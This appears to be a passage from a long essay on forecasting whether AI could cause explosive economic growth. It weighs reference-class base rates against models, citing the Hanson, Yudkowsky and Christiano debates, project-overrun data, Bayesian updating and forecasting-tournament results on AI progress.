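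The model shows that the universe could look silent even if explosive growth were widespread, but it is weak evidence that such growth is widespread. Hanson and colleagues infer, partly from the fact that we see no other civilisations, that civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, so the empty sky can't also confirm the model. Kipping notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the idea of unlikely steps. Humanity would also look less early if planets around small, long-lived stars were almost never habitable.

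Hanson and colleagues also treat the rate that matters for a forecast as unknown. This is R, the number of civilisations that never expand for each one that does. In a Twitter poll by one of them, the median guess at R for humanity was about 2.5, which would mean that roughly 30% to 40% of civilisations expand. R would have to be over 10,000 for even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy. So if explosive growth is common among civilisations, we should expect our galaxy to have nobody else in it.

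A better argument for Hanson's 2008 conclusion relies on our existence, not on the silence. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, use the self-indication assumption, which favours theories on which more observers would be in our situation. Civilisations like ours can be very common if few of them expand, but they must be rare if most do, or there would be no empty space left for newcomers. The rule therefore divides the probability of each possible share of civilisations that expand by the share itself. Someone who initially thought shares of 90% and 0.1% equally likely should end up favouring 0.1% by 900 to 1.

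In their model, finding nobody in a survey of the sky doesn't change this result. But the self-indication assumption is controversial, and Olson's figures for visibility rely on it too. The main alternative treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist, and Kipping finds that under that assumption we can infer little from our existence about how full the universe is. Even if Olson and Ord are right that the share is low, the cause could be anything that stops a civilisation from expanding, including extinction or a decision to stay at home. A civilisation that grows explosively could still die out or choose not to expand.

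## When a model should outweigh a base rate

Some of the best evidence for starting from past cases comes from ordinary projects. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer the book would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. Fox realised that about 40% of them had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. His own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's because he hadn't applied what he knew about other teams to this one. The book took eight more years, and nobody used it.

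Kahneman says the close match between Fox's figures and the result was a fluke. But experiments found the same habit of underestimating how long one's own work will take, even when one knows how long similar work took before. He and Tversky called this the planning fallacy. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes two of these experiments. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with earlier work. In the other, detailed plans made people's forecasts for their Christmas shopping less accurate. People who described such plans expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who gave no plan expected to finish four days before, but both groups finished three days before.

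Forecasts for large projects also tend to be optimistic. Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, has collected records of 16,000 projects in 136 countries. Mauboussin and Callahan report that 47.9% of them met their budgets, 8.5% met budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) gives nearly the same percentages for a larger version of the database.

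The 0.5% figure makes projects look worse than they are. A project has to pass three tests at once, and one that goes 1% over budget fails just as one that costs triple does. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, also points out that the database isn't freely accessible and that it measures benefits by first-year demand, such as the number of vehicles on a new road. A project can miss that forecast and still be worth building. The Sydney Opera House was very late and far over budget, but is now one of the best-known buildings in the world.

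Flyvbjerg's data are more useful to a planner when they show the whole range of results. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes 172 completed road projects, of which 40% cost at most 10% more than planned and 80% cost at most 32% more. A planner who wants an 80% chance of keeping a similar road within budget should add 32% to the estimated cost. The British government adopted this method for large transport projects in 2004.

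Details of the new project can still change the forecast. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends guessing where the project falls within the range of past results, then moving that guess toward the average because it is probably too extreme. Suppose similar roads overran by 20% on average, and an engineer who has studied the new road expects no overrun. If such guesses vary as much as the actual overruns and have a correlation of 0.3 with them, the corrected forecast is an overrun of 14%.

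These methods work when people have done a task many times under similar conditions and recorded the results. Start-ups fit that description fairly well, so the record of past ventures is a sound starting point for judging Hanson's founders. An economy in which machines do the research has no close precedent, so success in forecasting essays and road projects doesn't show that counting past cases would work there too.

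Claiming to be an exception is not enough to justify setting aside the base rate, though. In an interview with the Project Management Institute, the Oxford researcher Alexander Budzier said he had found that the biggest warning sign of a cost blowout is a team saying its project is unique. He thinks such teams stop learning from earlier projects. Some of the teams may have been right, since new kinds of projects are presumably harder to plan, but in that case being unique made their projects go worse than the record suggested.

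### Choosing the past cases

Yudkowsky wrote his post because people were using the outside view to end arguments about AI. A LessWrong commenter had grouped the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, and said such beliefs had never come true. Hanson grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and forecast an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to choose a reference class, he would pick the origin of life and the moment when human design took over from evolution, and would conclude that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will look foolish.

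The three reference classes imply, respectively, no change, a much faster world economy and a complete break with the past. Whichever happens, the people who chose the matching class can say afterwards that it was obviously the right one. Yudkowsky preferred to list the underlying events without their labels and ask how much each one shows about AI.

He contrasts such classes with homework. A forecaster who has seen students finish hundreds of assignments a day or two before the deadline is predicting one more case much like the others. In a later discussion he turned this into a rule: if the new case differs from the past cases more than those cases differ from one another, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. The rule excludes many bad comparisons, but it can admit a bad one when the past cases have little in common. Animal brains and steam engines are so different from each other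 that AI might well pass as a member of Hanson's class.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the argument and that the two views are ends of a continuum. He cared about how well grounded a forecaster's categories are. Outside views mostly rely on surface features that have proved useful before, while inside views rely on concepts about inner workings and longer chains of inference. He asked Yudkowsky to check how well earlier forecasts based on "intelligence" and "self-improving" had turned out. His request and Yudkowsky's are both fair, and a forecaster could do both.

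People who agree on the past cases may still disagree about the forecast. In the same comments, one participant thought the record of earlier contacts between peoples was the obvious guide to meeting aliens. Another asked why one shouldn't extend the trend in those contacts, which had become more peaceful as technology advanced, to "super-peaceful aliens".

By 2021 people were using "outside view" for so many things that Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed dropping the term. He had heard it used for extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that a claim sounded too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The research on planning supports those uses but provides little evidence for the rest. Yudkowsky worried that people would start calling all these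 methods "reference class forecasting" instead. Another reader objected that even treating this Christmas as similar to the last ten is a judgment, so the homework case differs from the AI case only in degree.

### Smooth industries and sudden breakthroughs

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about which technologies AI resembles. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has enormous effects. He also argued that when many people work on something valuable, they find the easy improvements quickly, and progress is fairly smooth after that. His precedents included computers, semiconductors, cars, trains, solar panels and genome sequencing.

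Yudkowsky answered that having nearly all of a technology often brings almost none of its effects. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but none was an aeroplane that flew 80% slower. The precursor to Fermi's nuclear pile was the same pile an hour earlier, when it was almost critical. He knew of no cryptocurrency released a year before Bitcoin that had all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon.

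Christiano replied that inventions that arrive suddenly are usually unimportant at first. Engineers had to improve the Wright Flyer a great deal before it mattered, and by then aviation was becoming an industry. The atomic bomb was about the most abrupt case he found plausible, but the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and he thought nuclear weapons needed several more years and tens of billions more before they were clearly a better use of military money. He also argued that AI developers try to make each version useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness.

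Yudkowsky thought this missed the point of the chimpanzee comparison. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small number of genetic changes gave hominids the ability to do a huge range of new things, so there must be designs where small changes have that effect. That is good evidence that such a jump is possible, but it doesn't settle whether AI developers will find such a design before weaker systems have transformed the economy.

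They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano first estimated that it and its successor had put Go programs about five years ahead of the earlier trend, then raised this to about ten after checking the figures. He thought such a large jump was possible because so few people had been working on Go. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody might have picked the rating scale in hindsight to make the jump look smaller, but Christiano pointed out that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014.

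Readers of the exchange noticed that Christiano's rule depends on how broadly one defines a field. In 1903 few people were building heavier-than-air machines, but many were working on flight, if that includes balloons and airships. Progress looks more abrupt when one defines the field more narrowly. After a sudden breakthrough in AI, someone could defend the rule by saying that the particular technique had been a small field of its own. Christiano answered by looking at all technologies with heavy spending and large effects. He believed that only a small fraction of their progress came abruptly.

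Christiano was less certain than this summary might suggest. He gave about a 30% chance that world output would double within one year without first doubling over four years, and a 10% to 20% chance of something like Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario. He had thought the first scenario would be unprecedented, until a reader mentioned a data set in which the doubling time of world output had fallen that sharply twice, around the beginnings of farming. Christiano accepted the correction but doubted the data.

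### Tests for a fair choice of class

Any case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data can't show which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but has fewer members. Under the rule of three, a forecaster needs about 3,000 cases without a success to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, and there have been far fewer industrial revolutions than that.

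Forecasters can make it harder to pick a reference class for the answer it gives by choosing the class before looking up its rate, counting every failure, and then testing the method on older cases. Pritchett and Summers's method passed such a test when it forecast China's slowdown. Roodman's curve failed one when he used it to predict nineteenth-century growth from earlier data.

Working out the rate for several reasonable reference classes also helps. If they all give less than 1%, choosing between them makes little difference, and a model has to be very good to outweigh them. The rates for OpenAI ranged from 0.045% to 17%, depending on the class. When the range is that wide, past cases leave the answer very uncertain, so a forecaster has more reason to rely on a model.

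### Combining a base rate with evidence

Bayes' theorem shows how far evidence should move a forecast from the base rate. The simplest version uses odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the venture succeeds / chance of the evidence if it fails)

Suppose that in some class of ventures, one succeeds for every 1,000 that fail. If a piece of evidence is 100 times as common among successes as among failures, then among ventures with that evidence, one succeeds for every ten that fail, a chance of about 9%.

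| How many successes show the evidence | How many failures show it | Odds multiply by | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9% | 10 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 50% |

The top row contains Hanson's strongest point. Nearly all the failed ventures also had a coherent story about why demand would grow, so such a story barely changes the odds, however persuasive it is.

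Evidence strong enough for the lower rows usually consists of results the venture has already achieved. Under the power law fitted earlier to venture returns, one deal in 9,800 returns a thousandfold, compared with one in 20 among deals that return at least a hundredfold. Learning that a deal has reached a hundredfold therefore multiplies the odds of a thousandfold return by about 500. Anthropic's revenue was evidence of this kind by 2025, but an investor in 2021 had only the company's plans and the people behind them.

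The factors by which pieces of evidence change the odds can be multiplied together only if the evidence is independent. If three experts each give an independent opinion worth a factor of 5, together they multiply the odds by 125. If all three read the same report and repeated its conclusion, the factor is still 5. Hanson's founders treated their many demand models as independent evidence, but the models, though different in structure, all came from the founders' own assumptions. Models of an intelligence explosion also share much of their mathematics and data, so a dozen that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

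Bayes' theorem can't correct a base rate of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. If a forecaster gives an event zero probability because it has never happened, no evidence can raise that forecast, even evidence that the event is under way.

### Allowing for a wrong model

A model often supplies a probability directly. A forecaster then has to combine that probability with the chance that the model is right:

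P(event) = P(model right) × P(event if right) + P(model wrong) × P(event if wrong)

Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of explosive growth, the forecaster thinks the model has a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise the base rate applies. With a base rate of 0.1%, the combined forecast is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 5.1%. With a base rate of one in a million, it is about 5.0%. Once the forecaster gives the model a 10% chance of being right, a lower base rate barely changes the forecast.

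The 10% chance that the model is right needs evidence, such as how often similar models have been right. If one in 1,000 had been, the forecast would fall from 5.1% to 0.15%. Without such evidence, this method doesn't answer Hanson's objection. His founders could as easily have given their fast models 10% as 0.1%, and every venture with such a model would then have a 5% chance of earning billions.

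The track record of models of explosive growth is too short to be much use. Von Foerster's population curve, Roodman's output curve and Hanson's preferred series of growth periods all predicted faster growth for recent decades than the world has had. After three misses out of three, Laplace's formula gives the next such model a 20% chance of being right, but with so few cases, a 10% or 1% chance is also consistent with the record.

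Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the same argument about very small risks, that a calculation can't justify more confidence than we have in the calculation itself. Physicists had calculated that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was extremely unlikely to destroy the Earth. If such a calculation gives a risk of one in a billion but has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, most of the uncertainty comes from the possible mistake.

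Using a base rate assumes that the new case belongs with the past ones. Suppose a careful count of past cases gives a rate of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the new case doesn't belong with them. If the outcome would have a 10% chance in that situation, its overall chance is about 0.1%, a thousand times the base rate. Past cases can therefore make explosive growth from AI look unlikely, but they can't justify odds of one in a million unless we are almost sure that AI belongs with them.

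### What earns a model more trust

Sometimes a model should clearly outweigh a base rate. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks how to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity. A sensible forecaster would calculate the energy released and the size of the area destroyed, not extend the history of economic growth. Nor would anyone judge the collider safe because it cost only a small fraction of world output.

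But those examples rely on physics that people have already tested on many other problems. The first nuclear chain reaction is a better comparison for a new technology. In 1942 no pile had gone critical, so the base rate was zero. Fermi's team expected theirs to work because they had already measured how neutrons multiplied in a series of smaller piles. A model can outweigh a base rate of zero when people have tested its parts separately and the new case combines them in a known way.

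Models of an AI explosion have not reached that standard. People have measured some of the parts, such as how much research effort it takes to double the efficiency of AI software, but most of the estimates are too uncertain to show whether growth would speed up or taper off.

Successful predictions would also help justify trusting a model over a base rate. In 2021 Christiano complained that Yudkowsky expected AI to be unlike earlier technologies but offered no prediction that anyone could check before it was too late. Yudkowsky doubted that a sudden takeoff would allow such predictions. He may be right, but if so, nobody can use early successes to decide whether to trust his model.

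Hanson made a related complaint in the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. His critic had called it arbitrary to estimate rates from historical trends but, Hanson argued, offered no other method and only appealed to uncertainty. The critic answered that designs for extremely capable AI exist and are probably fairly simple, so the path to one need not be long. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't provide a rate either.

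### How forecasters have done on AI

Forecasting tournaments give some idea of how these approaches perform. Superforecasters are the roughly 2% of people in a large US government-funded tournament whose forecasts were consistently exceptional. They tend to start from base rates and revise often. According to Mauboussin and Callahan, they are comfortable with numbers but don't formally use Bayes' theorem.

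In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity and related trends. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Both the superforecasters and the experts badly underestimated AI.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
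|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying those ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four depend on how fast AI improves, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four, which would favour the experts by about 3 to 1.

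The forecasters, including the AI experts, underestimated how fast AI would advance, but they were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Carbon capture experts had forecast hockey-stick growth, but the amount removed stayed nearly flat. The forecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

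Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

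*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes other contests in which forecasters underestimated AI progress, run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated benchmark scores by the widest margin. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities came closest to how often the predicted events happened. Machine learning researchers did better by the second year, but superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

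Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against what happened over the following 18 months and found much the same order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it somewhat. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months generally took between six and eighteen. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress. However, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks, though too low on revenue growth.

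Company leaders did so well even though they have the same reasons to exaggerate as founders asking for money, which counts somewhat against Hanson's argument. But these contests cover a few years of one technology during a boom, when anyone who always predicted rapid progress would have scored well. They also compare groups of people, not methods, so superforecasters may have lost because they relied on base rates or because they knew less about AI. Many of the best forecasts may have come from extending recent trends, which requires neither a class of similar cases nor a theory of why AI improves.

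Hanson's use of the outside view has done poorly on AI. In September 2019, he told AI Impacts in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that he thought human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. He said the boom at the time looked like earlier ones, each of which had also produced impressive demonstrations. Seven years later, AI was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, and a century now looks far too long.

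None of these results concern explosive economic growth. A forecaster who ignored AI and predicted that the world economy would keep growing at about 3% a year would have done well so far. Short-term accuracy is also weak evidence of who is right in the long run. In the 2022 tournament, it had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100. Forecasters have at least responded to their mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that by spring 2026 both groups expected AI to have more impact than they had nine months earlier.

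### Acting on a small chance

Someone who gives explosive growth a 5% chance thinks it probably won't happen, but may still have good reason to prepare for it. How much is worth spending on preparation depends on how unlikely the growth is. Suppose a badly managed AI explosion would do $10 trillion of damage, and some precaution would halve the chance of it. At a 5% chance the precaution is worth up to $250 billion, at 0.1% up to $5 billion, and at one in a million only $5 million.

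People who reject such reasoning often compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide how one lives. Hanson has said that worriers justify large cuts in AI progress with this kind of calculation. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that many AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or more, which isn't tiny. People routinely insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. The comparison with Pascal is fairer when someone multiplies a one-in-a-trillion chance by an astronomical number of future lives, because nobody can tell one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion.

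When to act depends on how much warning there will be. Hanson gave the example of an AI breakthrough expected, on average, in 200 years. If it could come all at once in any year, the chance of it coming next year is 0.5%, which he agreed would be high enough to justify acting now. If AI improves through many small steps, it will arrive close to the expected date, and people can wait until they see it coming. Hanson thought small steps were more likely because most innovation in other fields has come that way.

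He also listed disadvantages of starting early. Later generations will know more and have more resources, and a public that has heard too many early alarms may ignore the one that matters. He compared early work on AI safety to asking people in the year 1000 to prevent nuclear war. But he advised waiting only until a problem appears in some substantial form. AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, so his reasons for waiting are much weaker than in 2019.

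Investors have a further problem because they choose which unlikely ventures to bet on. Suppose an investor assesses 100 ventures, each with a true chance of one in 10,000 of returning billions, and typically misjudges that chance by a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 320 times too high, so the most promising-looking venture will seem to have a chance of about 3%. Errors matter far more here than in an ordinary growth forecast, because a chance of one in 10,000 can be overestimated by so much.

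The investor can correct for this by moving the estimate back towards the base rate, and should move it further if ventures' true chances differ less. If true chances also vary by a factor of ten, an estimate of 3.2% should fall to about 0.18%, which is still above the one in 2,000 (0.05%) that Hanson's investors need. If they vary only by a factor of two, it should fall to about 0.016%, and the investment loses money on average. An investor who judges start-ups no better than the partners Kerr and colleagues studied, whose scores barely correlated with eventual returns, should stay very close to the base rate.

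Investors can more easily accept a small chance of success in each venture when they hold many. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* argues that people who treat each decision as unique avoid too many reasonable risks, because they overlook how gains and losses average out across many decisions. A society can't spread its risk over many AI explosions as a venture fund does over many start-ups, so the average outcome is a poorer guide to which risks to take when one bad result would be permanent.
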